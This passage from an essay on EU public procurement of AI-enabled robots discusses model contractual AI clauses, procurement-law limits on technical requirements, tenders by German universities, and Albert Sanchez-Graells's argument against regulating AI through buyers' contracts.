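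There is more evidence of interest in the clauses than of their use. On its page for an earlier version, *EU model contractual AI clauses*, the Public Buyers Community invited public bodies to use the clauses voluntarily and to decide case by case which parts were proportionate. The EU draft built on contract terms for algorithms that the city of Amsterdam had already written, so at least one large city thought such terms practical. Public buyers have published little about what happened once the EU version was in a signed contract, such as whether anyone carried out an audit.

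Lawyers have been quicker to recommend the clauses to companies. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* calls them an increasingly reliable source of best practice for private contracts. The law firm Cooley's guide for AI companies, *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, also presents them as a tool for private organisations. Wall and Cooley both sell advice on such contracts, and neither counts the companies that have adopted the terms, so this is weak evidence that the clauses have spread to private contracts. But copying contract text takes almost no effort, so the wording could plausibly spread further than the safety practices behind it.

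### What procurement law allows

Directive 2014/24, the main EU law on public purchasing, allows European public buyers to set technical requirements only if they relate to the goods or services in the contract and are proportionate to the contract's value and purpose. The hospital can specify how its 20 robots must stop. The robots its supplier sells to supermarkets aren't part of the contract, so the hospital can hope for spillover to them but can't require the supplier to give them the same design.

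The buyer may refer to a standard, but must add the words "or equivalent" and accept a bidder who proves that another solution meets the requirement equally well. If a tender cites ISO 13482, the hospital must therefore consider a robot tested another way, and someone there must judge whether the other test is as good. The buyer may also ask for a certificate from a recognised body, but must accept equivalent certificates, and other proof if a bidder could not obtain the certificate in time through no fault of its own. These rules protect new robot firms and make it harder to insist on certification while few laboratories offer it.

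The rule on brand names has already come up in a tender for a humanoid robot. The Technical University of Dortmund sought a platform that it identified as the Unitree G1 EDU-U6, according to Patterno's tender listing, *Humanoid Robot Platform for Technical University of Dortmund*. The directive allows buyers to name a product only where the contract justifies it or where they can't otherwise describe what they need precisely enough. In the second case, they must accept equivalents. Equivalence is hard to define for a university whose software already runs on one model. The Technical University of Munich avoided this problem in a tender for laboratory robot arms, listed by Stotles, by describing the required functions without naming a brand.

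European law also limits a buyer's freedom to reject CE-marked products on safety grounds. A Greek hospital had rejected CE-marked surgical stitches because its surgeons distrusted the knots. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice held that the hospital could not reject them directly on safety grounds and had to take its concerns to the responsible national authority. The case was about medical devices, but a hospital that distrusts a CE-marked robot might face the same objection. The hospital is in a much stronger position if it specifies in the tender what the robot must do on its wards, such as stopping within half a metre on a wet floor.

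A 2025 purchase in Munich shows how little of this may appear in practice. The Publications Office of the EU's *Humanoid Robot* (2025) records a tender by the Technical University of Munich's robotics institute, published on 13 February with a deadline of 14 March. Despite the title, the university wanted a "Bimanual Mobile Manipulator for Geriatronics Tasks", a two-armed robot on a moving base for research on helping older people. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, won the contract on 10 April for €243,192.39.

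The notice gives price as the award method, so any safety requirement had to be a minimum in the specification, and bidders gained nothing by exceeding it. Bidders also had only 29 days, which is too short to get a new type of robot through an outside assessment. A buyer who wants certified robots has to announce this long before the tender opens, as the GSA did when it gave carmakers 15 months. The Munich institute was buying a research machine, and its staff know more about robots than most buyers do, so a loose tender may have been sensible there, but a care home that copied it would take a bigger risk.

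The Commission published an evaluation of the procurement directives in October 2025 and put a new Public Procurement Act in its 2026 work programme. The stated aims include simpler procedures and a preference for European products in strategic sectors. Parliament and the Council must agree on the text, which usually takes well over a year, so robot tenders in 2027 will almost certainly follow the 2014 directive. Simpler procedures would help small buyers, but a European preference might lead buyers to focus on a robot's origin at the expense of its safety, as has happened in the United States.

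### The case against regulating by contract

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, calls the 2025 update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He finds the commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. In a 2024 book on digital technologies and procurement, he argues more broadly that governments should not leave the regulation of AI to their buyers at all.

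According to this argument, a clause that requires appropriate accuracy has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a figure and a way to measure it. Purchasing departments rarely have people who can do that, so they turn to the supplier or to industry-written standards. The supplier then has a large say in the rules that are supposed to restrain it, and the contract makes those rules look as if the government had set them.

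Buyers are also badly placed to be regulators. A regulator has no stake in whether a particular product succeeds, but a hospital that has spent its budget on 20 robots needs them to work and depends on the supplier it may have to report, fine or suspend. The people most at risk, such as patients and visitors, aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. Sanchez-Graells would therefore give the task of regulating to an independent authority that approves AI for public use before anyone deploys it.

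The experience of earlier buyers supports much of this. Many NHS bodies used software without the required safety cases, and the Pentagon could seldom check its suppliers' cybersecurity scores.

Independent certification can largely make up for a buyer's lack of expertise, and the Machinery Regulation partly takes this approach by requiring a notified body to assess safety functions that use machine learning. But the manufacturer chooses and pays that body, which tests against standards written by committees with many industry members. The industry therefore still has influence, even though the decision no longer rests with an inexperienced hospital. Certification also doesn't help much yet with the risk of robots falling, because the standard isn't finished.

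Buyers can also pool their expertise, which EU law allows through joint tenders and central purchasing bodies. The American bomb squads did this well with the help of NIST, which had no stake in any of the robots. The network that wrote the model clauses pooled the legal drafting but left each buyer to set the technical figures. A shared European annex for delivery robots, with stopping distances, test floors and a number of trials, would answer Sanchez-Graells's criticism better than another revision of the legal text.

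Contract terms can be defended as better than nothing until the law applies. In Europe that will be August 2028, and the law may never cover robots sold before then. Sanchez-Graells would answer that weak safeguards can be worse than none if they make people feel safe. This is a serious objection to terms that ask for "appropriate" oversight or accuracy, because a buyer without expertise can't tell whether the supplier has delivered them.

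This argument is much less convincing against terms that give the buyer information or a simple power. A hospital doesn't need an engineer to require access to the logs, a report of every injury within a day, or the right to switch the robots off during an investigation. A supplier has little room to interpret such terms in its own favour, and anyone can see whether it has kept to them. Sanchez-Graells is therefore largely right that contracts are a poor place to set safety standards for robots, but the argument doesn't count against using contracts to monitor the robots' safety.

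The hospital still has a conflict of interest, since a manager who receives an embarrassing accident report may prefer to file it away. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the supplier to send each report to the national authority for machine safety at the same time as to the hospital. The authority may not act on the report, but it has less reason to ignore it because it doesn't depend on the robots to deliver linen.
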